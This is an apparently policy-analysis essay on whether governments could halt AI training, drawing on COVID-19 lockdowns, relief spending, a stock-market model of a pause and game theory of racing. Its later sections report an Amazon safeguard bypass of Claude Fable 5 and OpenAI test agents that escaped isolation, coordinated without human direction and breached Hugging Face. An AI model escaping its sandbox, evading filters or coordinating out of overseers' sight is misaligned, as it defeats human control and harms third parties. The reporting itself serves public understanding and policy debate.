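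### Would AI be on the list?

Under the 2020 list, an AI company's data centres would have stayed open. That would seriously hinder an order to switch off existing systems, but it would hinder a ban on training much less. Nobody's work depends on a model that doesn't exist yet, so new models are closer to nonessential, however valuable they might eventually be. Governments closed restaurants' dining rooms but left their kitchens open, and a training ban would likewise restrict one activity in data centres rather than shut down a whole industry.

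Exemptions would do more damage to a halt than they did to a lockdown. Letting zoo staff go to work added a few contacts in a country that had cut out millions, and the virus still spread more slowly. If a government let one military laboratory or one medical project train a more capable model, that one exemption could produce the system the halt was supposed to prevent. Defence officials and drug companies would certainly ask for exemptions, and many of their requests would sound more reasonable than those made for shooting ranges during lockdown.

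### What governments paid

Congress passed six relief laws in 2020 and 2021. *COVID-19 Relief* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, puts their total at about $4.6 trillion. The two largest were the CARES Act of 27 March 2020, worth about $2.2 trillion, and the American Rescue Plan Act of March 2021, worth about $1.9 trillion. The biggest items across all six were $859 billion in direct payments to households, $833 billion in business loan programmes and $702 billion in unemployment benefits.

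These three items total $2.4 trillion. At Jones's figure of nearly 4 percent of GDP, the economy lost a little over $800 billion of output in the first year. The government therefore handed out nearly three times as much as the economy lost, not counting the money for hospitals, schools and states. Some people still lost a great deal because the payments didn't closely follow the losses, but the typical voter did not have to bear the full cost of the closures that year.

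The British government announced the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, usually called furlough, on 20 March 2020, three days before it ordered people to stay at home. Employers could claim 80 percent of the wages of staff who had no work to do, up to £2,500 a month each. By the time it closed in September 2021, the scheme had supported 11.7 million jobs at a cost of £70 billion, or about £6,000 per job, according to HM Treasury and HMRC's *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* (2023).

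HM Treasury and HMRC estimate that the scheme directly protected about 4 million of those jobs, which implies that most would have survived without it. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had earlier estimated that it saved around 8 million people from unemployment. Both departments were evaluating their own scheme, though three outside reviewers checked their work. The departments also estimate that about £3.5 billion was lost to error and fraud. The whole British response, including furlough, cost more than £370 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg.

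The International Monetary Fund's *Database of Country Fiscal Measures in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) puts the fiscal measures that governments worldwide had announced by the autumn of 2021 at $16.9 trillion. That figure covers extra spending and tax relief planned for 2020, 2021 and later years, but not the benefits that governments pay automatically in any recession.

Governments borrowed most of this money by selling bonds. Buyers would normally demand higher interest when a government sells trillions of dollars' worth at once. In 2020 central banks prevented this by creating money and buying government bonds from investors, which kept interest rates close to zero. The bank MUFG (2021) estimated that American monetary stimulus, largely such purchases, had reached $5.5 trillion by late 2021.

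Poorer countries couldn't pay compensation on anything like the same scale. Rich countries and China accounted for more than 90 percent of the debt added worldwide in 2020, and all other emerging and low-income countries for about 7 percent, according to the IMF's *Transcript of October 2021 Fiscal Monitor Press Briefing* (2021). Yet many poorer countries locked down too, including India, which closed its whole economy with comparatively little to offer the people it put out of work. Countries therefore didn't need to offer compensation to adopt a lockdown, but compensation probably made one easier to keep in force, because a family with no savings and no income will go out to work even if the law forbids it.

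A government that wanted to do the same with AI would start from a worse position. The debt from 2020 remains, and the spending is often given as one reason for the inflation that followed. GAO (2025) reported that inflation was still elevated in March 2025 and that estimates of fraud in the American relief programmes ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. Voters who remember the inflation and the fraud may be less willing to pay for another emergency.

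### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

Estimating the cost of compensation for an AI halt requires knowing who would lose from it. In May 2026 Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published a model of how a pause would affect share prices. He wanted to protect his own investments, which are heavily in AI, and to judge how much political opposition a pause would meet.

In his scenario, accidents and job losses frighten governments in late 2027. An international agency then restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028, capping it at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, and AI progress slows to a fifth of its previous speed. Some of the idle computers switch to running existing systems, which becomes cheaper. Investors expect development to resume in 2030 under rules that allow about half as much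 progress as there would have been without them.

McCluskey's median estimate is that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would immediately fall 27.8 percent. The parts of the market most involved in AI would fall between 34 and 69 percent.

| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | $3 trillion | 68.9% | 63.9% |
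| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Largest cloud companies | $22 trillion | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | 27.8% | 17.6% |

He expects companies outside AI to recover almost completely within a year, because part of the initial fall would be panic and forced selling. The remaining losses would be concentrated in a few dozen companies.

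He warns that the figures depend on "fairly arbitrary assumptions", some of which will prove wrong. The most important is how central AI has become to the economy by 2028. The index falls 18.9 percent if AI is one technology among several and most of its value comes from existing models, and 35.9 percent if AI dominates growth and depends heavily on new training. He also assumes that without a pause investors would expect economic growth to climb to 30 percent a year by 2040. AI companies would then be earning $200 trillion a year, well above current world output. Anyone who finds that far-fetched should expect either a smaller fall or a collapse in AI shares even without government intervention.

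One output of the model looks wrong. Its summary lists an implied loss of $840 trillion in the value of AI companies, more than 20 times the value of all four AI sectors in the table before the pause. The table's losses for those sectors add up to a more plausible $16 trillion, so they can't come directly from the calculation behind the $840 trillion figure. The estimates are best treated as one well-informed investor's unusually detailed guess.

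A fall of 27.8 percent would be painful, but the S&P 500 lost about a third of its value between 19 February and 23 March 2020, and governments kept adding restrictions throughout. The index had recovered by August, helped by the central bank and by investors' belief that the closures would end. McCluskey expects the economic damage to create only "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken a pause, and thinks voters who fear for their jobs may push against weakening it.

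### Could the losers be compensated?

Workers would be the cheapest to compensate. Suppose that all 4.7 million of the temporary jobs that the American Edge Project expects from data-centre construction existed at once, that each paid $60,000 a year, and that a halt ended every one of them. Covering 80 percent of their wages for a year would cost:

4.7 million × $60,000 × 0.8 = $226 billion

That is about 5 percent of what the six relief laws provided. The true number would be lower because those jobs are spread over several years and some sites would still open. AI researchers earn far more, but there are few of them and most could find other work quickly.

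On McCluskey's figures, shareholders would immediately lose $20 trillion, more than four times the American relief effort. No government would cover that loss, and none did so in 2020, when relief went to wages, rent and loans, and share prices were left to recover on their own. If the $40 trillion of shares that households now hold fell by 27.8 percent, households would lose about $11 trillion. If they cut their annual spending by two cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by about $220 billion a year, or 0.7 percent of GDP. A government could offset that with the usual remedies for a recession, without giving money to the AI companies.

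Paying the companies directly might be harder politically than financially. In March 2020 few people begrudged help to closed restaurants, which had done nothing wrong. The owners of an AI company would be asking taxpayers to replace the profits from a product that the government had just declared too dangerous to build. Sacks had to deny wanting a bailout even when nobody had proposed a halt. But if the companies get nothing, they have a strong reason to fight the order, so a government might still want to secure some cooperation, for instance by paying them to use idle computers for safety research.

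Letting people keep using existing systems reduces the bill more than any of this. In McCluskey's model, AI revenue falls only 2 percent, from $930 billion in 2027 to $911 billion in 2028, the first year of the pause. The industry mainly loses growth that year, since revenue would otherwise have reached $1.52 trillion. An order to switch the systems off would put most of the $930 billion at risk, along with the business of every customer that had reorganized its work around them. Those customers would have a claim to compensation much like the restaurants', but almost no claim under a training ban.

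The effect on the stock market is worse than the effect on revenue, because investors pay for growth they expect years from now. Even when McCluskey assumes that most of AI's near-term value comes from existing models, the index falls 22.2 percent.

### Fifteen days and nineteen months

On 16 March 2020 the White House asked Americans for "15 days to slow the spread". Two weeks later it extended the guidelines to the end of April. When Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, announced the first lockdown, he promised that the government would review it after three weeks. The UK's furlough scheme was supposed to run for at least three months. In the summer of 2020 the government expected to close it after eight months, but it ran for nineteen.

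Governments usually asked the public to accept a closure of a few weeks, then asked for more when those weeks were over. It is hard to know how many people would have agreed to nineteen months at the start, when politicians themselves didn't know they would need that long.

Output recovered quickly once businesses reopened. American GDP rose by about 7 percent in the third quarter of 2020 and passed its pre-pandemic level in the first half of 2021, though employment did not recover until the middle of 2022. Compensation helped, since a restaurant that had kept its lease and its cooks could open the next day. HM Treasury and HMRC estimate that British output in 2021 would have been about 1.8 percent lower without the furlough scheme. The scheme was still supporting 1.14 million jobs when it ended, yet unemployment hardly rose afterwards.

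A halt to AI could begin the same way, with a six-month ban that the government renews if researchers are still worried. A short ban gives companies a reason to wait instead of fighting it. They would keep their staff, run their existing models and plan for when it ends.

Investors may not believe that the ban is short, however, especially when its best-known supporters say it could last decades. McCluskey's results suggest that the promised length would make little difference to them. In his model, the S&P 500 falls 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year pause. The strictness of the rules afterwards matters more, because he assumes that governments that have stopped AI once will keep restraining it. His model doesn't cover a halt with no end date, since investors in it always expect training to resume.

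An open-ended halt would also make furlough pointless, because the scheme paid people to stay attached to jobs that were coming back. If the jobs aren't coming back for decades, the government should pay for severance and retraining instead. Those payments would end after a few years even if the halt didn't, so the government could afford to compensate workers for a long halt. Severance and retraining would do nothing for a company whose whole value lies in the models it has yet to train. Such a company might accept a two-year ban as a delay, but would treat a permanent one as confiscation.

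### The end of zero-COVID

China is the best example of a government trying to keep emergency restrictions in place indefinitely. Its zero-COVID policy aimed to stamp out every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns. The policy lasted almost three years, and Chinese households received much less direct help than American or British ones. In the spring of 2022, most of Shanghai's 25 million people were confined to their homes for about two months. The economy grew by 3.0 percent that year, against an official target of about 5.5 percent.

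On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that COVID restrictions had trapped the victims, and protests spread to several large cities. On 7 December the government dropped most of its rules on testing, quarantine and lockdowns. It had not finished vaccinating the elderly or stocked enough medicine, and the virus reached most of the population within weeks. Officials reported nearly 60,000 hospital deaths by 12 January, while some outside estimates of the death toll exceed a million.

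Both sides can use this history. China's government kept a very costly policy for years, long after other countries had given up theirs, so it is possible to sustain an economic loss with no end date. But China's government can suppress opposition in ways that an elected one can't, and even there the policy ended abruptly.

The Omicron variant was another part of the reason, along with the protests. It spread so easily that each outbreak needed more lockdowns than the last, so the policy cost more every month while working less well. A halt to AI would face a similar problem, because better chips and training methods would force the government to keep lowering its limit and monitoring more laboratories to get the same protection. Enforcement would therefore cost more over the years, even if the economic losses shrank.

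China could also have used the time it gained from zero-COVID to vaccinate more old people, and then reopened gradually. For AI, the equivalent would be safety research good enough to justify lifting the halt. A government would need to fund that research from the first day and state what result would be sufficient. Otherwise the halt might end as zero-COVID did, when people lost patience with it, and companies would resume training with better chips but without having learned how to control what they built.

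## Whether governments act before harm is visible

By the time most governments locked down in March 2020, COVID-19 had killed thousands of people and overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy. The AI disaster that worries people most is one in which systems nobody can control kill or disempower most of humanity. It hasn't happened, and it might leave no government able to respond. If governments accept large losses only after people start dying, the lockdowns are poor evidence that any of them would halt AI in time.

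### Italy, Britain and New Zealand

Governments differed widely in how much harm they had seen at home before they acted. The table uses the totals each government announced at the time, which missed many infections because tests were scarce.

| Date (2020) | Decision | Confirmed cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Italy locks down 11 towns | about 150 | 3 |
| 9 March | Italy extends restrictions to the whole country | 9,172 | 463 |
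| 22 March | Italy closes non-essential industry | 59,138 | 5,476 |
| 16 March | Britain advises people to avoid social contact | 1,543 | 55 |
| 23 March | Britain orders people to stay at home | 6,650 | 335 |
| 23 March | New Zealand announces a lockdown | 102 | 0 |
| 25 March | New Zealand's lockdown takes effect | 205 | 0 |

Italy best supports the objection that governments act only once harm is visible. Its government acted quickly in a few small towns, but it restricted the whole country only after hundreds of deaths. It closed the factories, the step that cost industry most, only after more than 5,000 deaths.

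New Zealand shows that a government can close most of its economy before anyone in the country is known to have died of the virus. Jacinda Ardern, the prime minister, announced one of the strictest lockdowns in the world when the country had about 20 confirmed cases per million people. Italy had about 150 per million when it announced its national lockdown on 9 March. New Zealand's first known death from the virus came on 29 March, four days after its lockdown began.

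But Ardern could point to deaths elsewhere. Announcing the lockdown, she said that New Zealand had 102 cases, "but so did Italy once", and warned that cases could double every five days. At that rate, 102 cases become more than 100,000 in 50 days (102 × 2^10 = 104,448). People could already see the effects of rapid spread in Lombardy.

New Zealand could use Italy's outbreak to predict its own because the virus behaved in much the same way everywhere. No country has yet lost control of a very advanced AI system and suffered a disaster that others could learn from. If the worst fears are right, the first such disaster would affect every country, so none could prepare by watching another.

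### Whether Report 9 was persuasive by itself

Britain is a better test of whether a projection can persuade a government. On 16 March, the day the government advised people to avoid social contact, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published a paper known as Report 9. They simulated a population of individuals who could infect one another at home, school, work and elsewhere, then tried different policies on it.

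Ferguson and colleagues projected about 510,000 deaths in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything. Isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping older people away from others might halve the number of deaths, but at the peak, patients would still need about eight times as many intensive care beds as Britain could provide. The alternative was to cut contact between people so sharply that the epidemic shrank. They thought a government might have to keep this up, at least on and off, for 18 months or more, until there was a vaccine.

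These numbers were frightening but not entirely new. Applying Report 9's death rate of 0.9 percent to the British governments' own worst case, in which 80 percent of 67 million people caught the virus, gives about 480,000 deaths:

67 million × 0.8 × 0.009 = 482,400

Ministers had the means to work this out in February and still did little.

Italy's outbreak and its lockdown both influenced Ferguson and his colleagues. They wrote that they had concluded only in the previous few days that Britain needed the stricter policy, after data from Italian and British hospitals had improved their estimates of how many patients would need intensive care. Earlier plans had assumed half as many. Ferguson later told The Times that scientists had thought Europeans would never accept a Chinese-style lockdown, but that when Italy imposed one, "we realised we could".

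President Trump's decision at the end of March to extend the American guidelines also rested on both kinds of evidence. He cited the projection of 2.2 million deaths and described the body bags and refrigerated trucks he had seen in television footage of a hospital in Queens, near where he grew up.

The deaths in Italy alone did not move the British government to act, since it waited two weeks after Italy's national lockdown before ordering its own. It seems to have acted only once it had both a projection of what would happen at home and a visible disaster abroad that made the projection believable. There are many projections of harm from AI, but they are much weaker than Report 9. Epidemiologists could draw on a century of data about epidemics, while estimates of the risk from AI rest largely on expert opinion, and the experts disagree enormously.

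### The debate about warning shots

People who doubt that projections about AI will ever be enough to make governments act often hope that a warning shot, a limited disaster that reveals the danger, will do so. Pessimists reply that COVID-19 should have been a warning shot for engineered pandemics, yet dangerous research on viruses continued for years.

The pseudonymous writer lc (2022) rejected that comparison in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Most people regard a pandemic as a natural event, but they would blame an AI disaster on the company that built the system. A closer parallel would be the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, after which American regulators made reactors much harder to build. The accident caused no confirmed deaths, although well over 100,000 people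 fled the area.

In the comments, lc described the kind of disaster that might lead to severe restrictions on AI. A large technology company releases an AI agent, and people install it in household devices, power networks or military equipment. The agents then openly attack people and kill many of them. Politicians compete to condemn the company, which closes its AI research, and Congress creates a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration. lc did not expect this exact disaster, but thought the political reaction would follow fairly easily if it happened.

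Several commenters doubted that the public would know whom to blame. Donald Hobson imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. In his scenario, some experts blame an AI system that hacked the controls, and others blame terrorists, human hackers or an accident. A year later there is a fairly convincing case that AI was responsible, but the disaster is no longer news and nobody knows which system did it.

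Another commenter pointed out that nuclear regulation had barely restricted nuclear weapons. By analogy, governments might stop ordinary people from buying powerful chips but exempt the big laboratories, which would defeat the purpose of a halt.

The size of the incident might matter even more. A commenter called Bucky expected strong regulation and international agreements after a large AI disaster but not after a small one, and thought small ones were more likely because weaker systems would come first. Someone else worried that a small disaster could do harm by leading people to assume that later ones would be no worse.

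Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the post's title was too confident. He thought a warning shot might delay dangerous AI or speed it up, and was unlikely to make a civilization that was failing badly at the problem handle it well. lc agreed with the last point, so the two differed less than the title suggests. A government might respond to a disaster by halting AI research and still have no good plan for what to do during the halt.

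In another online discussion, in 2024, about what it would take to convince sceptics, one participant cited a study of forecasters who disagreed about the danger. Even if a series of incidents killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion of damage, the sceptics would raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe only from 0.10 percent to 0.25 percent, possibly because they expected the public to react so strongly that the danger would pass. The participant was unconvinced because even a ten-year global pause would end, and governments hadn't used the years after COVID-19 to prepare for the next pandemic. Another participant replied that AI systems could do an enormous amount of safety research in ten years, and that a world willing to enforce such a pause would probably fund it.

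A sceptic who raises their estimate of extinction risk from 0.10 to 0.25 percent has multiplied it by two and a half but still thinks extinction very unlikely. That person might support a halt anyway, because an AI system that has killed 100,000 people is a good reason to stop building similar ones, whatever one thinks about extinction. It may therefore take less to change what governments do than to change what people believe about the worst case.

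### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government acted against an AI model before anyone had reported serious harm from it. Anthropic had released two models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems.

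On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for every customer. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, this was the only way to comply. The company's other models stayed available.

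Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the order under export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. A section of a 2018 law lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets it require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

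Both were hard to justify, since the order applied to foreigners from every country, and the department had previously advised companies that using software over the internet is not an export. Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the legal basis "novel and uncertain". A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the head of the export control bureau later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the law didn't require them to.

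The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* maintains that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same code, though Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official instead blamed the action on the company's unwillingness to address the government's concerns.

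The suspension lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed some trusted organizations to use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in a letter that Fortune (2026) quotes. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, and had promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. It released an improved version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It has since put *Claude Fable 5.2* on general sale.

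Officials took a leading product away from its users three days after its launch because of what someone might do with it, which is evidence against the claim that governments act only after visible harm. Anthropic says it had deployed the product to hundreds of millions of people.

The order is much weaker evidence that a government would halt training. It limited who could use two finished models, and Anthropic remained free to train better ones, though it had to keep the two existing models from its foreign staff for two weeks. Export law would be poorly suited to halting training, because an American company that trains a model at home with American staff exports nothing. The government also wanted the suspension to end. InfoQ (2026) quotes David Sacks, who had compared stopping AI progress to halting the economy, as saying that the administration hoped Fable would return to general release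 "as soon as possible".

*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. The lack of a framework may have made the June order easier to issue, since few procedures could delay it, but it would also make a long halt easier to challenge in court.

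### The Hugging Face breach

A month later AI agents did cause visible harm, though nobody was hurt. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with many of their usual safeguards switched off. The tests were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the agents got out by exploiting weaknesses in OpenAI's research systems. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

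According to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*, OpenAI found that the agents had turned a system for managing software packages into a message board, where they coordinated without human direction. It also found that they had combined login details exposed online with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its machines and download four private code repositories. In a later lawsuit, California put the number of agents involved at about 700.

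OpenAI had built the agents and could watch them directly, but it was also late to respond. It noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, after the attack was over. According to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, the company had seen its models reaching the internet weeks before the breach and later admitted that earlier signs could have prompted a faster response.

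In some respects, this was the sort of incident lc had in mind. The agents acted on their own, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility within days, so there was no long argument like the one Hobson imagined. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of its kind the company has identified. But nobody died, and most people had probably never heard of Hugging Face.

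The companies came closest to a halt. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organizations during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training. OpenAI then said it would pause further work with its most capable models until it was confident in its additional safeguards. The Associated Press reported this as a pause in training.

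These pauses resemble voluntary distancing more than a lockdown. OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful, because the agents had compromised its systems and exposed it to lawsuits. That kind of caution could end once the company thinks it has fixed the immediate problem, even if more capable systems remain dangerous.

Congress reacted quickly but mostly with questions. Within two weeks of the breach, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). CyberScoop explains that the bill would let CISA, the agency that published the list of essential workers in 2020, order frontier AI companies to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The bill is closer to an emergency measure than to a halt, since a company could keep training new models as long as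 it could switch them off.

In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into OpenAI. He called its leaders' decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Senators from both parties demanded information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, could take these inquiries further.

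The White House did not follow its June order with a stricter one. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. Around the same time Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

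The states have been more aggressive. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a group of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI, and on 16 November California sued the company. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California wants fines of $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state also wants court orders, which could matter much more if they restricted how OpenAI trains and tests its models. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

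So far Bucky's prediction has held up well. A small disaster brought investigations, a bill, a lawsuit and a voluntary agreement, but not a government order to stop training. It is too early to be sure, since courts and Congress often take years.

The two episodes also show that whether a government acts depends on more than visible harm. In June federal officials suspended a product that had caused no known damage, but in July they did not halt training after agents had broken into another company. One likely reason is that the government already claimed power over exports and could treat a product on sale to foreigners as one, whereas the July attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had never released. Another is that a halt to training could cost more, because nobody knows what fix would justify ending it. Officials expected to lift the June order as soon as Anthropic fixed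 a specific fault.

### What the public says about a halt

Many Americans already supported restraint in AI development in April 2023. That month, after more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers had called for a pause, the polling firm YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Depending on the wording, between 58 and 61 percent supported it and between 19 and 23 percent opposed it. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked a similar question with a neutral option and found 51 percent in favour and 25 percent against.

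In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI more capable than humans. Sixty-four percent thought nobody should develop such AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. The 64 percent includes people who would accept superhuman AI after enough testing, and it is hard to object to waiting until something is "safe and controllable". Gallup gave people a more explicit trade-off earlier that year, and 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, though keeping rules is a much milder measure than a halt.

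These polls all came before the Hugging Face breach, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. They do suggest that a government could find majority support for a halt in principle without waiting for a disaster. But people who tell a pollster they favour a pause in AI give up nothing, whereas people in Britain who supported the first lockdown were agreeing to stay at home that week. A better test would be to ask whether respondents would still support a pause if it cut the value of their retirement savings by a quarter.

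## Whether states halt when a rival might not

A government that thinks frontier AI is dangerous has to consider what other governments will do. This mattered much less for lockdowns in 2020. Denmark's lockdown reduced infections in Denmark whatever Sweden did, so Danish ministers didn't need Sweden's agreement. If the United States halted AI training alone, China could go on training and might end up with the stronger economy and army. Americans would also still be exposed to any system that a Chinese company lost control of.

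### Copying without a treaty

Governments locked down at about the same time without signing any agreement. Hale and colleagues called this a copycat effect, and Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) tested for it directly in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, published in PNAS. They examined whether governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, became more likely to adopt a restriction once others had, allowing for the state of their own outbreaks. They found that other countries' policies had a strong influence. The most democratic countries were slower to start but more likely to follow their neighbours. Some countries may therefore have locked down too early or too late for their own outbreaks.

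States were copying measures that few people had studied. As late as 2 April 2020, Imai, Gaythorpe and colleagues (2020) noted in *Adoption and impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19* that there had been comparatively little research on how well social distancing worked against COVID-19.

Copying a neighbour was still a reasonable bet, because a country that locked down got most of the benefit itself. New Zealand, for example, did well while the virus was spreading almost everywhere else. But the benefit varied between countries. *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach, 2022) compared 40 countries in the first wave and found that restrictions had worked better in New Zealand, Switzerland and Iceland than in France, Singapore or South Africa.

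Sweden's neighbours could use border controls to protect themselves from the consequences of its lighter restrictions. When Denmark and Norway reopened to each other's tourists in June 2020, they left Swedes out. Border controls would not protect a country from an AI system that nobody could control.

Governments cooperated less well over vaccines, which were scarce. In January 2021 the European Union began requiring permits for vaccine exports, and in March Italy blocked about 250,000 doses bound for Australia. India, a major vaccine producer, held back most of its exports that spring as its own cases surged. Each dose Italy sent to Australia would have left one fewer for Italians, whereas an Australian lockdown took nothing from Italy. AI is more like vaccines than lockdowns, because governments see an advantage in getting it first. Competition over AI may be harsher, since countries that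 got vaccines late still got them, while people who fear losing an AI race expect the loser to stay behind.

### When racing pays

A simple game shows how this changes the decision. Two states each choose whether to halt or to race, meaning to train more capable systems as fast as they can. Each cell lists the state's own payoff first and its rival's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | Rival halts | Rival races |
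|---|---|---|
| **State halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival halts, the state gets 4 by racing and 3 by halting. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by halting. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for the rival. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had halted.

Even with public support, a country would struggle to slow AI development alone. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), a post by josefely, explains why to readers who want a slowdown for ordinary reasons, such as fear for their jobs. It cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

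Now suppose each state thinks racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because it doubts it could control what it built. Halting is now better if the rival halts, by 3 to 2, but racing is still better if the rival races, by 1 to 0. Each state does best by matching the other, so if both halt or both race, neither has a reason to switch.

The choice then depends on how likely the rival is to halt. If that probability is *p*, halting is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Halting is better when

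3*p* > *p* + 1, or *p* > 1/2

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, similarly argues, though without numbers, that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence even if the two governments never trust each other.

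The next table compares these cases with two others. In one, racing ruins the state that does it. In the other, the state chooses whether to lock down against a virus, so "halt" means locking down and "race" means staying open. The table shows only the state's payoffs, because the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Case | If the rival halts: halt / race | If the rival races: halt / race | Better choice |
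|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone is worth 4 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 | Race |
| Racing alone is worth 2 | 3 / 2 | 0 / 1 | Do what the rival does |
| Racing ruins the racer | 3 / −10 | 0 / −10 | Halt |
| Lockdown | 3 / 1 | 2 / 0 | Lock down |

The table does not include the industry's share of GDP, but size has some effect because halting a larger industry costs more. If that cost took half a point off each payoff for halting, a state in the second case would still prefer to halt when its rival did, by 2.5 to 2. A large enough cost would reverse that preference. But a state could want to race even for an AI industry worth a thousandth of its GDP, if it thought the technology would decide wars.

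### How dangerous racing would have to look

The third case in the table is too simple because it assumes that a disaster would stay in the country that caused it. If the rival's AI killed everyone, the people in a state that had halted would die too.

A better version gives each racing state a separate chance, *d*, of causing a catastrophe worth −10 to both states. Otherwise they get the payoffs in the first table, where racing alone is worth 4. If the rival halts, racing is worth

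4(1 − *d*) − 10*d* = 4 − 14*d*

This is better than the 3 from halting only if *d* is below 1/14, or about 7 percent.

If the rival races, a state that halts gets 0 or the catastrophe, which averages −10*d*. If it races too, there are two chances of disaster, and both states survive with probability (1 − *d*)^2. Racing is then worth

(1 − *d*)^2 − 10(1 − (1 − *d*)^2) = 11(1 − *d*)^2 − 10

Halting is better once *d* exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent.

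A government that estimates the risk of catastrophe at below 7 percent should race, one that estimates it at above 9 percent should halt whatever its rival does, and one in between should halt only if its rival does. If the catastrophe is valued at −100 instead of −10, both thresholds fall to about 1 percent. A government's choice can therefore change from racing to halting while AI's share of GDP stays the same.

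The case for halting alone assumes that each country's chance of causing a disaster is independent of the other's. If Chinese and American companies used much the same methods, their systems might fail for the same reason, and a second racer would add no danger. A state that halted alone would then lose the race and still face the whole risk, so racing would be better unless disaster was certain. Being very pessimistic about AI is therefore not enough reason for one country to halt. Its halt also has to remove some of the danger, which is more likely if that country is well ahead.

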